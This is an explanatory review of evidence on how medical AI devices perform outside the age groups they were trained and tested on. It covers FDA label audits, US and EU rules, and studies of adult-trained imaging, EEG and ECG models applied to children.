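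If a dataset omits patients' ages, later developers can't give more weight to the few children in it, test a model on them separately or even know they are there. Large general-purpose models make this more pressing because they need so many images. MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in many kinds of scan, draws on 26 public datasets and nearly 1.6 million pairs of images and outlines. Erdman and colleagues estimate that its sources include 14 children among 8,508 patients. Organisers can choose to include children, as the yearly Brain Tumor Segmentation challenge did in 2023 after using only adult scans from 2012 to 2022.

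### What device labels reveal about children

Companies also train on private data, so public datasets are an imperfect guide to the products that hospitals buy. Device labels are a second source of evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices and publishes a summary of each decision. In *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, Brewster, Nagy and colleagues (2024) read the summaries for 876 AI devices that reached the market by March 2024. The summaries listed 149 devices (17%) as authorised for use in children and 292 (33%) as restricted to adults. They did not mention children for the other 435, about half.

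Only 242 of the 876 summaries (28%) gave any information about patients' ages in the validation data, which the company used to test the finished device. Among the 149 devices authorised for children, 28 had validation data that included children and 22 had data from adults only. Brewster and colleagues could not tell whether the data for the other 99 included children. Some summaries gave only an average age and its spread, which doesn't show whether any child took part.

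The figure of 28 out of 149, or 19%, is therefore a minimum. The share would be 85% if the companies behind all 99 unclear devices had tested them on children. The 22 devices tested only on adults are more troubling, because their labels cover patients whom the reported tests left out. However, the FDA's reviewers see more than the public summary, and some of these devices may perform tasks that depend little on age, such as removing noise from an image.

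*FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined 952 devices listed by November 2024 and found that only 42 (4.4%) had labels for children, compared with the 17% reported by Brewster and colleagues. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues counted a device only if its statement of intended use gave specific ages under 18. Another 102 devices had statements that covered "all ages" or mentioned adults and children in general terms. Including them would bring the total to 144 devices, or 15%, so the treatment of these general labels probably explains most of the gap between the two audits.

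| Audit | Devices examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brewster and colleagues | 876 | Authorised for under-18s | 17.0% |
| Zapotoczny and colleagues | 952 | Specific ages under 18 on the label | 4.4% |
| Zapotoczny and colleagues | 952 | "All ages" or similar wording | 10.7% |
| Study cited by Laborie and colleagues | 213, radiology only | Clearly labelled for children | 1.9% |
| Study cited by Erdman and colleagues | 692 | Approved for children and openly evaluated on them | 3.2% |

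The 3.2% in the last row is lower than Brewster and colleagues' 17% because it is based on a stricter test. Applying that test to their data also gives 3.2% (28 of 876 devices).

Differing definitions of a child add to the confusion. For devices, the FDA counts patients as paediatric until their 22nd birthday, so a product for people "18 years and older" technically covers some paediatric patients. By that definition, Zapotoczny and colleagues would have counted 116 paediatric devices instead of 42. The additional 74 were for people aged 18 or over.

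A hospital can easily mistake a label that doesn't exclude children for evidence that the device was tested on them. In Brewster and colleagues' data, the labels of 584 of the 876 devices (67%) either include children or don't mention them. Companies reported testing 40 of the 876 (4.6%) on children, and 12 of those 40 were not authorised for children. The "all ages" labels call for similar caution, because Zapotoczny and colleagues found no registered clinical trial for any of the 102 devices with such a label and so could not check whether children had taken part in testing.

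### Results by age, and trials that leave out older patients

A device tested on a wide range of ages can still fail in one age group, and an overall result would hide that failure. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found that 505 of 903 devices had a reported clinical performance study. Of these studies, 117 gave information on age subgroups (23% of the studies, or 13% of all the devices). That information may be no more than the number of patients in each age group, because the researchers counted summaries that described the subgroups, whether or not they gave accuracy for each.

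Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. They searched ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public register, for trials linked to the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They found one for 34 of the devices. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices and three of the trials. Nine of the 34 trials reported results for any subgroup, and four reported them by age. These findings don't contradict Windecker and colleagues' figure of 117, because most company studies in FDA summaries never appear on the register.

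Almost all of the 34 trials excluded children. Fewer excluded people aged 75 and over, but Abulibdeh and colleagues single out neurology as a field where this happened. Only six trials were in neurology, so one trial moves the percentage by 17 points, and the finding is weak evidence about neurology devices in general. The exclusion still matters because strokes and dementia mostly affect older people, and a trial that excludes people aged 75 and over leaves out many of the patients a hospital would use the device on.

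Companies may have tested other devices on older patients without registering or publishing the work, and Abulibdeh and colleagues would have missed those tests. Their count covers only the testing that a hospital can check for itself.

### What US rules require

US rules do little to fill these gaps. Zapotoczny and colleagues report that federal regulations on device labels contain no instructions about age, whereas those on drug labels do. The FDA expects companies to validate AI devices clinically, but Brewster and colleagues explain that companies don't have to say whether the tests included children. The law sets no separate standard of evidence for children's devices, and FDA reviewers decide case by case how much evidence to ask for. They may well ask for more when a device is meant for children, since the median review took 162 days for devices with specific children's ages on the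 label and 134 days for the rest.

The usual route to market also limits the evidence. About 97% of the AI devices in these audits went through the 510(k) pathway, in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale and does not always need a new clinical study. Windecker and colleagues found 218 devices whose companies had reported doing no clinical performance study, and another 180 whose documents gave no information either way. If the earlier product was never tested on infants, the new one can also reach the market without being tested on them.

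After a device goes on sale, manufacturers have to report certain harms and malfunctions to the FDA, which keeps a public database of these reports. The system relies on someone noticing a problem, so it is poorly suited to detecting performance loss that has no obvious signs. A company can also agree on a change control plan with the FDA in advance, which allows specified updates without a new application. Zapotoczny and colleagues suggest using such plans to extend adult devices to children, with a commitment to collect data on children after the launch.

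Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device, and so falls outside these rules, if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with medical information of the kind clinicians normally use, support a health professional's decision, and let that person independently review the basis for its recommendation. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, explains how the agency applies these conditions. Chest X-ray software remains a device because it analyses images. A program that offers advice from a few entries in a child's health record may not be one, depending largely on whether the doctor can check the basis for its advice. None of the device audits include software outside the definition, so they don't show how often its developers tested it on children.

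The FDA is still working out its approach to devices built on generative AI, which produces text or images. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports that the agency has published a discussion paper on how to evaluate these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards, with comments due by 19 October 2026. The paper does not impose any duties on manufacturers.

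### What EU rules require

The EU's written rules require more. Its Medical Device Regulation requires a device's instructions to specify the intended patient group, and requires manufacturers to collect and analyse performance data throughout the device's life. It does not prescribe age bands, so "adults" can be a sufficient description for a product that hospitals will use on both 30-year-olds and 90-year-olds.

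The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. Training and test data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system is meant to be used on. The instructions must give the system's performance for specific groups "when appropriate". The developer must also consider whether the system could harm people under 18, and monitor it after sale. Most of these duties depend on the intended use, so a company that sells chest X-ray software for adults can meet the duty on representative data without including any infants, even if some hospitals later use the software on infants.

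These duties do not apply yet. An amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Checking the effect will be difficult because, as Windecker and colleagues point out, Europe has no dedicated public list of authorised AI devices that could be used to repeat the American audits.

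## Tests of imaging models outside their training ages

An audit can show that a company never tested its product on infants, but someone has to run the product on infants' images to find out how well it works on them. Most researchers test retrospectively, running the unmodified adult-trained model on stored images of children and comparing its output with expert readings.

The choice of reference answer can greatly change the result. A biopsy is more reliable than an expert's reading of the image, but doctors biopsy only suspicious findings, so a study that relies on biopsies leaves out the easy cases. Results in children should also be compared with results in adults, ideally from the same model at the same operating point on images from the same hospital, but few studies include this comparison.

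### Twenty studies, but fewer groups of children

Laborie and colleagues searched for tests of this kind published between January 2014 and June 2025. From 5,642 abstracts, they kept 20 studies that ran an unmodified adult model on patients under 21 and reported numerical results. Half of the studies tested commercial products, and the test groups ranged from 30 to 7,357 patients.

Performance was lower in children in 18 of the 20 studies. It fell most for models that search an image for lesions, and results were worst in children aged two and under, whatever the task. Laborie and colleagues did not calculate an average fall because the studies measured such different things.

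A second review, by researchers at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, reached much the same result. *How are adult-trained radiology AI models faring in pediatrics?* (Carey, 2025) reports that the researchers found 15 studies, and that only two models, both for outlining organs on CT, did about as well in children as in adults. The two reviews probably share many of their studies, so the second only weakly confirms the first.

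The count of 18 out of 20 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the studies used the same children. Laborie and colleagues found three groups that appear in more than one study, so they count 16 separate groups. Their tables suggest further overlaps that they did not mark. Two pneumonia studies used the same films from a hospital in Guangzhou, two studies of organ outlines used the same 359 CT scans, and two studies of lung outlines appear to share 161 chest films. The number of separate groups is probably nearer 13.

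The adult results used for comparison are even weaker. At most eight of the 20 studies seem to have run their own tests on adults. The others took an adult figure from the manufacturer or an earlier paper, or gave none. Figures taken from elsewhere involve different patients, scanners and experts, and any of these differences could produce a gap that looks like an effect of age.

### Chest X-ray software

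Excluding heart size, Lunit's chest X-ray software was wrong on 238 of Shin and colleagues' 2,273 films. Babies under one accounted for 46% of these errors, one-year-olds for 21%, two-year-olds for 15% and three-year-olds for only 2.5%. The software was wrong on about a quarter of the 759 films from children aged two and under, and on about 3% of the rest.

Subtracting the older children's results from the totals gives a rough sensitivity of 53% and specificity of 84% at age two and under, compared with 86% and 98% above that age. In the younger group, the software raised about 89 false alarms and missed disease on about 102 films, nearly half of those that showed it. Normal anatomy such as the thymus can explain the false alarms but not the missed disease.

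High overall sensitivity for a single finding can also hide poor performance in the youngest children. The software detected 98.5% of the 67 cases of pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). In a later study by the same team, also reviewed by Laborie and colleagues, its sensitivity for pneumothorax at the adult operating point was only 50% in the youngest children. Pneumothorax is uncommon at that age, so this figure may come from very few cases.

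Agarwal and colleagues tested the same product on 958 consecutive patients aged 2 to 14. A radiologist read the films separately from the software, the original hospital reports served as a second reading, and two radiologists settled any disagreements. Sensitivity was similar at ages 2–6 (88.1%) and 7–14 (86.2%), but specificity was lower in the younger group (74.0% versus 90.3%), meaning more false alarms. The software reported a widened mediastinum in all six children who had one and in 71 who did not.

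The two studies report different accuracy for the software in older children. Shin and colleagues report 96.9% after excluding heart size and children aged two and under, which they call comparable to the manufacturer's figure of 97–99% for adults. Agarwal and colleagues' nearest equivalent, which covers findings in and around the lungs, is 85.3%, but their patients included two-year-olds and had more disease. The amount of disease matters because about 91% of the films in Shin and colleagues' older group showed none of the listed findings, so software that never marked anything would have been about 91% accurate on that group.

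The reading method probably explains much of the remaining gap, since Shin and colleagues' radiologist accepted or rejected the software's marks. If so, "comparable" is too generous. Agarwal and colleagues' study may also be biased, because Lunit is among the authors' affiliations, although they report that the company had no part in the design or analysis.

### Two pneumonia models on the same films

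In *CNNs trained with adult data are useful in pediatrics*, Rollan-Martinez-Herrera, Díaz and colleagues (2024) trained a pneumonia model on 32,088 X-rays from three public, mostly adult collections. They tested it on 14,859 other X-rays from those collections and on 5,856 X-rays of children aged one to five from Guangzhou. Its AUROC was 0.95 in adults and 0.82 in children.

Whether an AUROC of 0.82 is "useful", the word in the paper's title, depends on what the model is used for. The model classified about 75% of the children's films correctly, but 73% of those films showed pneumonia, so labelling every film as pneumonia would have been nearly as accurate. The AUROC is still well above 0.5, the level expected from chance, which shows that the model learned something that carries over to children.

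Morcos and colleagues (2023) ran TorchXRayVision, an open-source model, on the same films. Less than 5% of the model's training data came from children. According to Laborie and colleagues' tables, its AUROC was 0.74, with a sensitivity of 79.8% and a specificity of 67.7%. The AUROC matches the average of the sensitivity and specificity, as it would if it had been calculated from yes-or-no answers instead of scores, so it may understate how well the model ranks the children.

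Models trained on children have scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on the Guangzhou films, higher than the adult models. But Rollan-Martinez-Herrera and colleagues point out that researchers often train and test pneumonia models on the same collection. Such a model can learn one hospital's equipment and practices along with the disease, which may inflate its score.

The drop from 0.95 to 0.82 is also confounded, because the children came from a different hospital and country as well as a different age group. Rollan-Martinez-Herrera and colleagues tried to reduce one source of confounding by training the model on images cropped to the chest, so that it would rely less on the edges of the film. The share of the area outside the chest that influenced its answers fell from 8.7% to 2.3%. Properly separating the effects of age and hospital would require films of adults from Guangzhou, or of young children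 from the hospitals that supplied the adult films.

### Lung nodules and the problem of size

Software that searches CT scans for lung nodules shows the largest losses in the review. Hardie and colleagues (2023) tested two adult-trained detectors on scans of 59 children aged 4 to 17 with known or suspected cancer. They set both detectors to allow two false alarms per scan and counted nodules of 3 to 30 mm. FlyerScan, an older type of detector that relies on hand-chosen features, had a sensitivity of 83.9% in adults and 68.4% in children. The sensitivity of MONAI, a neural network, fell from 95.5% to 53.1%. A hospital that chose between them based on adult results would therefore have picked the less sensitive detector for children.

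The children's nodules were also about half the size of the adults', with a mean of 5.4 mm compared with 11.0 mm. This difference alone could lower a detector's sensitivity in children. A hypothetical detector might find 90% of nodules above 6 mm and 50% of smaller ones, whatever the patient's age. If 80% of adult nodules and 30% of children's nodules were above 6 mm, its sensitivity would be 82% in adults and 62% in children. A fair comparison between age groups should therefore use nodules of the same size.

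In *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence for pediatric pulmonary nodule detection*, Salman, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested commercial Siemens software on 30 patients aged 12 to 18. One of the authors works for Siemens. On scans with 1 mm slices, the software found 39% of the nodules, and Health Imaging's *AI primed for pulmonary nodule detection in adults* reports that 62% of its marks were correct. On 3 mm slices, it found 26% of the nodules. Leaving out the smallest nodules, which the software was not meant to find, raised sensitivity to 68% on 1 mm slices and 49% on 3 mm slices.

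Salman and colleagues quote an adult range of 68–100% from other studies. The result for larger nodules on thin slices is at the bottom of that range, and the headline figure of 39% is far below it. Most of these patients were teenagers with nearly adult lungs, which is another reason to suspect nodule size more than anatomy.

Missing a tiny nodule is often harmless in a healthy child. Tanimoto, Morin and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric pulmonary nodules*, describe two studies in which 33–38% of children scanned after an injury had at least one nodule, with an average size of about 3 mm. They suggest that nodules of 6 mm or less need no follow-up scan in a child without cancer. In a child with cancer, even a tiny nodule may be a metastasis, and surgeons may need to find every one before they operate. Nodule size may explain why the detectors missed so many in Hardie and colleagues' study,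 but the misses would still have mattered because those patients had cancer.

Image quality affects the count too. Applied Radiology's *CAD May Decrease Sensitivity of Pediatric Low-Dose Lung CT Scans* (2024) describes a later study that ran the same two detectors on standard and low-dose scans of the same young patients. FlyerScan's sensitivity was 76.9% at the standard dose and 66.8% at the low dose, and MONAI's was 67.6% and 62.3%. MONAI's standard-dose result is 14 points higher than in the earlier group of children, at the same number of false alarms per scan. A difference that large between two groups of children is a reason not to read much into any one figure.

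### Vertebral fractures

Alqahtani and colleagues tested software for finding fractures of the vertebrae, the bones of the spine. A user helps the program place points around each vertebra, and the program compares the heights between them, because a fractured vertebra loses height. SpineAnalyzer, the program in their first study, uses six points per vertebra, while a newer program, AVERT, uses 33.

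| Study | Program | Children | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alqahtani and colleagues, 2017 | SpineAnalyzer | 137 | 18% | 97% |
| Alqahtani and colleagues, 2019 | SpineAnalyzer | 50 | 26–31% | – |
| Alqahtani and colleagues, 2019 | AVERT | 50 | 36–41% | – |
| Alqahtani and colleagues, 2020 | AVERT | 420 | 80% | 90% |

AVERT's sensitivity was roughly twice as high in the 2020 study as in the 2019 study, but the studies differed in ways that may explain the gap. The 2019 study compared the program with the consensus reading of three radiologists, while the 2020 study used one radiologist and a different scoring system. In the 2020 study, 90% of the children had osteogenesis imperfecta, a disease that makes bones brittle, and they may have had more severe fractures. In that study, AVERT found only 46% of mild fractures.

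Normal vertebrae in growing children can be slightly wedge-shaped, and Laborie and colleagues explain that software often mistakes this shape for a fracture. In the 2017 study, however, SpineAnalyzer mostly made the opposite error, missing 82% of the fractures with a false-positive rate of only 3%. The explanation fits the 2020 study better, where the false-positive rate was 10%. If that rate applies to each vertebra, a child with 13 healthy vertebrae on the film would get about 1.3 false alarms on average.

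Whether these studies show a fall in performance in children can depend heavily on the adult figure used for comparison, which is taken from other studies. The 2017 paper quotes a sensitivity of up to 94% in adults, and the 2019 paper quotes 98%. The range given for the 2020 paper is 71–100%, with a specificity of 18–94%. AVERT's 80% and 90% in children fall within those ranges, so the 2020 study is poor evidence of a fall, although the review counts it as showing one.

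### Tuberculosis triage

Triage software picks out patients for further tests or ranks scans in the order a radiologist should read them. Laborie and colleagues found no original study of adult triage software in children, even though the American College of Radiology warned in 2022 that such tools could push children's urgent findings down the queue.

AuntMinnieEurope's *Review highlights opportunities and risks of AI in pediatric imaging* reports from an August 2026 review by Gupta and colleagues that one adult-trained system's sensitivity for tuberculosis was as low as 19% in children. "As low as" suggests that this was the worst of several results. Without the matching specificity and operating point, it is hard to know how much of the failure a different cut-off would fix.

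Low sensitivity is plausible because tuberculosis looks different in children. *PLUTO* (Rajaraman, Browning and colleagues, 2026) explains that the typical sign in children is swollen lymph nodes in the chest, which a frontal film can hide. It cites a study of children with confirmed tuberculosis in which frontal films had a sensitivity of 39.1%, rising to 53.6% when a side view was added. A sensitivity of 19% is still bad, but a fair comparison would be with about 39%, because frontal films alone limit how many cases a system can detect.

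### Outlining organs

Kumar and colleagues (2024) trained a model to outline seven organs on adult CT scans. Its Dice scores for individual organs ranged from 0.80 to 0.92 in adults and from 0.07 to 0.65 in children aged two and under. Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) tested TotalSegmentator and found that its average score fell modestly, but its scores fell by 40–49% for the adrenal glands and 30% for the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. Lhermitte and colleagues (2024) used brain scans of 20 children aged one to four to test three models that outline stroke damage. The best model scored 0.79 in adults and 0.57 in the children.

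Organ size is also a confounder here. A model that draws every outline 1 mm too far in would have a Dice score of 0.92 for a round organ 40 mm across but 0.84 for one 20 mm across, though it traced both edges equally well. This effect could explain a modest fall in scores in small children, but not a score of 0.07.

Results also depend on the type of model. The Dice score of 0.37 that Candemir and colleagues (2015) reported for the lungs of children under two came from a method that fits stored lung shapes to a new film. Rajaraman and colleagues (2023) tested neural networks on what appear to be the same films and some others. The best adult-trained network scored about 0.92 in the youngest group, although networks trained on adult data scored only 0.64 to 0.88 on 11 infant films that the researchers had held back. The 2015 result is therefore a poor guide to how current software performs.

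### Adult models that worked in children

Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a commercial program that outlines organs in the head and neck so that radiotherapy can avoid them. They used 137 CT scans from 98 patients, including 42 scans from 26 children as young as one. They found no significant difference between children and adults for any organ. Patients' position mattered far more than their age. When patients lay face up, as is usual, 13 of the 16 outlines were good enough for clinical use, but when they were face down or rotated, some Dice scores fell to between 0.0 and 0.1 at all ages.

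This is a real exception, but a less secure one than it appears. Twenty-six children are too few to rule out a moderate difference, especially in the very young. The study also excluded cases in which the program failed to locate the organs. If that happened more often in small children, the exclusion would have hidden the most important failures.

The other exception concerns thyroid nodules, which are lumps in a gland at the front of the neck. Ha and colleagues (2025) ran a program called AI-Thyroid on ultrasound images from 128 children in South Korea and the United States, and used biopsy or surgery to determine which nodules were cancerous. The AUROC was 0.913 to 0.929, compared with 0.922 to 0.938 in earlier studies of adults. Cancer was much more common in one group than in the other (41.0% and 17.8%), but the AUROC was similar in both, as expected from a pure prevalence shift.

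The patients' average age was 15.5, so the result provides little evidence about small children. The team also excluded 18 patients whose biopsies were unclear and who had no operation, so the result covers only nodules with a definite diagnosis and leaves out the patients for whom a doctor would most want help.

A different thyroid program did less well, so success with one program can't be taken as evidence for another. Yang and colleagues (2023) tested a model from Duke University on 139 patients with a median age of 17.5. Its sensitivity was 87.5%, almost the same as in adults, but its specificity was 36.1%, compared with 52% in an earlier study of 99 adult nodules. Radiologists reading the same young patients' images had an average sensitivity of 58.3% and specificity of 79.9%. The model caught more cancers than the radiologists did but raised many more false alarms.

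SLANT, a program that divides a brain scan into regions, may be a third exception, though Laborie and colleagues don't list it as one. When Bermudez and colleagues (2020) applied it to children aged two to four, it scored 0.82, higher than the 0.715 to 0.760 that the review gives for adults. The test set seems to have been about six children, so this is weak evidence.

These results suggest that adult models do best on teenagers or on body parts that change less with age. The evidence for this is thin because nobody has tested one model on many body parts in the same children.

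### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in ordinary prose. It has no fixed list of findings, so it can in principle describe a childhood disease that older software has no label for, but it can also describe things that aren't in the image.

In *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging*, Muringathuparambil, Maharaj and colleagues (2026) tested the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, a medical model, on adults' and children's chest X-rays. MedGemma had scored 83.8% on a standard set of chest X-ray questions (200 cases), compared with 77.3% for the best of three trainee radiologists, but this benchmark did not establish how well it would perform in children.

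MedGemma reported a normal heart and clear lungs on a film from an infant with a large pericardial effusion, a build-up of fluid around the heart, even though the heart's outline was greatly enlarged and round. Lunit's software had made the opposite error on a healthy infant's heart. In another child, MedGemma found a swallowed object on an upright film but missed it on a rotated film taken with the child lying down, where it also reported findings that the image did not support. In a child with confirmed tuberculosis, it described a shadow in the upper left lung but did not suggest the disease.

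Muringathuparambil and colleagues present these as individual cases and give no error rate for children or adults. MedGemma also failed to name tuberculosis in an adult with classic signs, so that failure at least was not specific to children. The cases show that a model with a good benchmark score can still make serious errors in infants, but not how often such errors occur or whether larger models make them.

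### From children to adults

Very few researchers have tested a child-trained model on adults. Rajaraman and colleagues (2026) describe PLUTO, a model that draws a box around the lungs on chest X-rays taken from the side. The team had 543 such X-rays of children from six countries and kept a fifth for testing. Only nine X-rays came from patients aged 11 or over, so the training data included almost nobody with an adult-sized chest.

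On children's films, PLUTO scored 0.88 at the original hospitals and 0.89 on 23 films from PadChest. The score is the model's precision averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how closely its box must match the expert's. Rajaraman and colleagues also tested PLUTO on 200 adult films from two collections and concluded that it carried over to adults, though they call this evidence preliminary.

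Finding the lungs is much easier than diagnosing a disease, because a box can be slightly too small and still be useful, and lungs appear in roughly the same place at every age. The result therefore doesn't imply that a model trained on children could diagnose adults, who have diseases that would rarely appear in its training data.

### Older adults

Researchers could use the same design for older adults by running a model on patients aged 65–74, 75–84 and 85 or over, and reporting sensitivity and specificity for each band. The studies above don't do this. The adult baselines in Laborie and colleagues' tables, where given, are figures or ranges for adults as a whole, so they don't show how accuracy changes after 65. Yang and colleagues compared their young patients with adults aged 19 to 82, whose average age was 53.

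An overall figure for adults is a poor substitute for separate figures by age group. Suppose a model detects a disease in 90% of ill adults under 85 but only 60% of those aged 85 and over, and the older group makes up a tenth of all ill patients. The overall sensitivity is 87%, which hides the much lower sensitivity in the older group.

Age-related change could cause false alarms in older patients, much as growth does in children. Wear can flatten or wedge an older person's vertebrae without a fracture, which may help explain why one range of specificities reported for the spine software in adults goes as low as 18%. The range isn't divided by age, so this is a guess. On chest films, Lunit's software reports fibrosis and calcification, which often remain in older lungs from past illnesses. Such a mark can be correct but useless to the doctor, and a study that counts only right and wrong marks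 would record it as a success.

Missed disease is harder to anticipate, partly because developers may remove difficult films before testing. Rollan-Martinez-Herrera and colleagues, for example, excluded films with two or more devices over the lungs. Laborie and colleagues' table lists this rule under the children's films, but the original paper applied it to the adult films. The AUROC of 0.95 therefore describes adults with fairly clear films, and many frail hospital patients would not have qualified.

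## Tests of prediction models outside their training ages

Many clinical models work from numbers and codes instead of images. A hospital's early-warning software may use a patient's pulse, blood tests and past diagnoses to estimate the risk of death or transfer to intensive care. Other models use an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, or an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's. Researchers can often test these models on a new age group without asking an expert to re-read old cases, because they can check the predictions against a later event, such as a death, or a second test, such as a heart ultrasound.

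### How age affects signals and records

Age can change the definition of the outcome as well as the inputs. *Generalizing intensive care AI across time scales in resource-limited settings* (Devadiga, Singh and colleagues, preprint, April 2026) defines shock, a dangerous failure of the circulation, using the ratio of heart rate to systolic blood pressure. In adults, a ratio above 0.7 commonly indicates shock. For children, the preprint's limit starts at 2.3 in the first three months of life and falls in steps to 0.77 after the age of 12. A two-month-old with a heart rate of 150 and a systolic pressure of 80 has a ratio of about 1.9, which is below the limit for that age but far above the adult limit. A model trained on adult labels would probably treat this baby as a clear case of shock.

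ECGs change with age too. The right side of the heart pumps against high pressure before birth, so a healthy newborn's ECG has a pattern that would be abnormal in an adult.

Missing values in a health record also carry information. Doctors tend to order a blood lactate test when they are worried about an adult's circulation, so a model can learn that patients without a result are at lower risk. With a small child, a doctor may skip the test just to avoid another needle. A missing result therefore means something different in the two groups, and filling it in with an average value doesn't correct for that difference.

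Missing data also affect which patients a test includes. In their analysis of shock, Devadiga and colleagues excluded patients without an arterial pressure line, so their results don't cover children whose doctors thought the line unnecessary.

Death and heart failure are much rarer in children than in adults, so the results of a test on thousands of children can depend on a few dozen cases.

### Seizure detection in both directions

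In *Weak supervision as an efficient approach for automated seizure detection in electroencephalography* (2020), Saab, Dunnmon and colleagues trained one neural network to detect the start of a seizure in children's EEGs and another of the same type to do so in adults', then tested both networks on both age groups. The recordings came from about 12,400 patients at a children's hospital and an adult hospital at Stanford, and the networks analyzed them in clips of 12 or 60 seconds.

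The researchers' training labels were the rough marks that technicians and trainees leave on recordings during routine work. A specialist checked a sample of these marks and found that only 37% corresponded to real seizures. The same specialist labelled the test clips, about 240 from adults and 250 from children.

| Test patients | Clip length | AUROC, trained on the same age group | Loss when trained on the other group | Implied AUROC |
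|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 12 seconds | 0.91 | 4 points | 0.87 |
| Adults | 12 seconds | 0.82 | 26 points | 0.56 |
| Children | 60 seconds | 0.93 | 14 points | 0.79 |
| Adults | 60 seconds | 0.94 | 7 points | 0.87 |

A point is 0.01 of AUROC. The last column depends on the assumption that Saab and colleagues compared the two versions on the same test patients, as their charts suggest. If so, the network trained on children was barely better than chance on short clips from adults.

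Differences between adults' and children's seizures may explain the result for short clips. Saab and colleagues point out that adults more often have seizures that begin in one part of the brain and develop slowly, while children have more seizures that involve the whole brain at once and are easier to recognise within 12 seconds. A network trained on children could learn the obvious pattern and miss the subtle one, while a network trained on adults would have to learn the subtle signs and might still recognise the obvious ones.

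That doesn't explain why the adult-trained network lost more on the longer clips. Perhaps a child's normal brain rhythms are slower than an adult's, and a 60-second clip contains more of them to mistake for a seizure. This is a guess, and with so few test clips, some of the asymmetry could be due to chance.

The experiment changed the hospital as well as the age group, and different staff had marked the two sets of recordings. A change of hospital can hurt performance just as much. Saab and colleagues found that a network trained on recordings from Temple University Hospital scored 24 points lower on Stanford's patients than the network trained on Stanford's recordings. On Temple's patients, the Stanford network scored only 4 points below the Temple network, perhaps because the Stanford training set was much larger.

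The network's raw score would be a poor estimate of the chance of a seizure, even in the age group that supplied its training data, because Saab and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of clips with and without seizures. Seizures are rare in real recordings. If one clip in a hundred contained the start of a seizure, the prevalence formula would reduce a score of 90% to about 8%.

Premature babies were not part of the test. The network needs readings from 19 electrodes, which don't all fit on a very small head.

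### Heart tracings in children

A damaged heart may pump out too little of the blood it holds. Doctors usually use an ultrasound scan to measure this as the ejection fraction, the share of the left ventricle's blood that leaves with each beat. Researchers build ECG models to predict a low ejection fraction so that fewer patients need the scan.

*Generalizability of electrocardiographic artificial intelligence* (Karabayir and Akbilgic, 2025) reports a test of an adult-trained model on children. Its developers trained the model on ECGs from a hospital group in North Carolina, then tested it on adults and children from the same health system, at the University of Tennessee. *ECG-based artificial intelligence for classifying left ventricular dysfunction and heart failure* (Karabayir, Gilbert and Valika, 2026) gives the same results for children. The table shows the AUROC for the full 12-lead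 ECG and for a version that uses only one lead, which a smartwatch can record.

| Condition | Children's ECGs with it | 12 leads: adults | 12 leads: children | One lead: adults | One lead: children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ejection fraction below 40% | 60 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Ejection fraction 40–49% | 45 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Heart failure with normal ejection fraction | 37 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

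The model detected the weakest hearts better in children than in adults, which is surprising because the causes of a weak heart differ between the two groups. *Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Cardiology*, a 2026 review, explains that children mostly have inborn heart defects, rhythm disorders and diseases of the heart muscle, while the blocked arteries common in adults are rare. Perhaps a very weak heart leaves a similar trace on the ECG whatever the cause. Heart failure with a normal ejection fraction is extremely rare in children and may well be a different illness from the one the model learned in adults, which would fit the model's poor result for that condition.

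However, the 0.97 may partly reflect differences in age. The children with low ejection fractions were on average 12.8 years old, compared with 8.7 for the children without heart disease. The model's adult patients with weak hearts were also older than the healthy ones, so it could gain from any feature that becomes more adult-like with age.

Sex may have helped the model in the same way. In the adult test group, 65% of patients with an ejection fraction below 40% were men, compared with 42% of those without heart disease. Among the children's ECGs, 88% of those in the lowest ejection fraction range came from boys, compared with 49% of the healthy ones. A model can detect sex from an ECG, but only from around puberty, according to Mayo Clinic's *Revolutionizing pediatric cardiac care through AI-enabled ECGs* (2025). A model that had learned to give male ECGs a higher score would therefore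 have an advantage with teenage boys. In the middle range, where only 18% of the children's ECGs came from boys, the 12-lead AUROC was lower than in adults. This pattern doesn't prove that the model used sex. Comparing boys of the same age would be a fairer test.

Karabayir and Akbilgic say the one-lead version carries over to children better than the 12-lead version, but there are too few cases to be sure. For heart failure with a normal ejection fraction, the 95% confidence intervals are nearly the same, at 0.56 to 0.74 with 12 leads and 0.58 to 0.74 with one.

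AUROC also does not measure calibration. About 3% of the adult ECGs from the North Carolina group came from patients with an ejection fraction below 40%, compared with 0.7% of the children's. If the model was calibrated for those adults and only the prevalence differed in children, a child with a score of 50% would have a true risk of about 19%.

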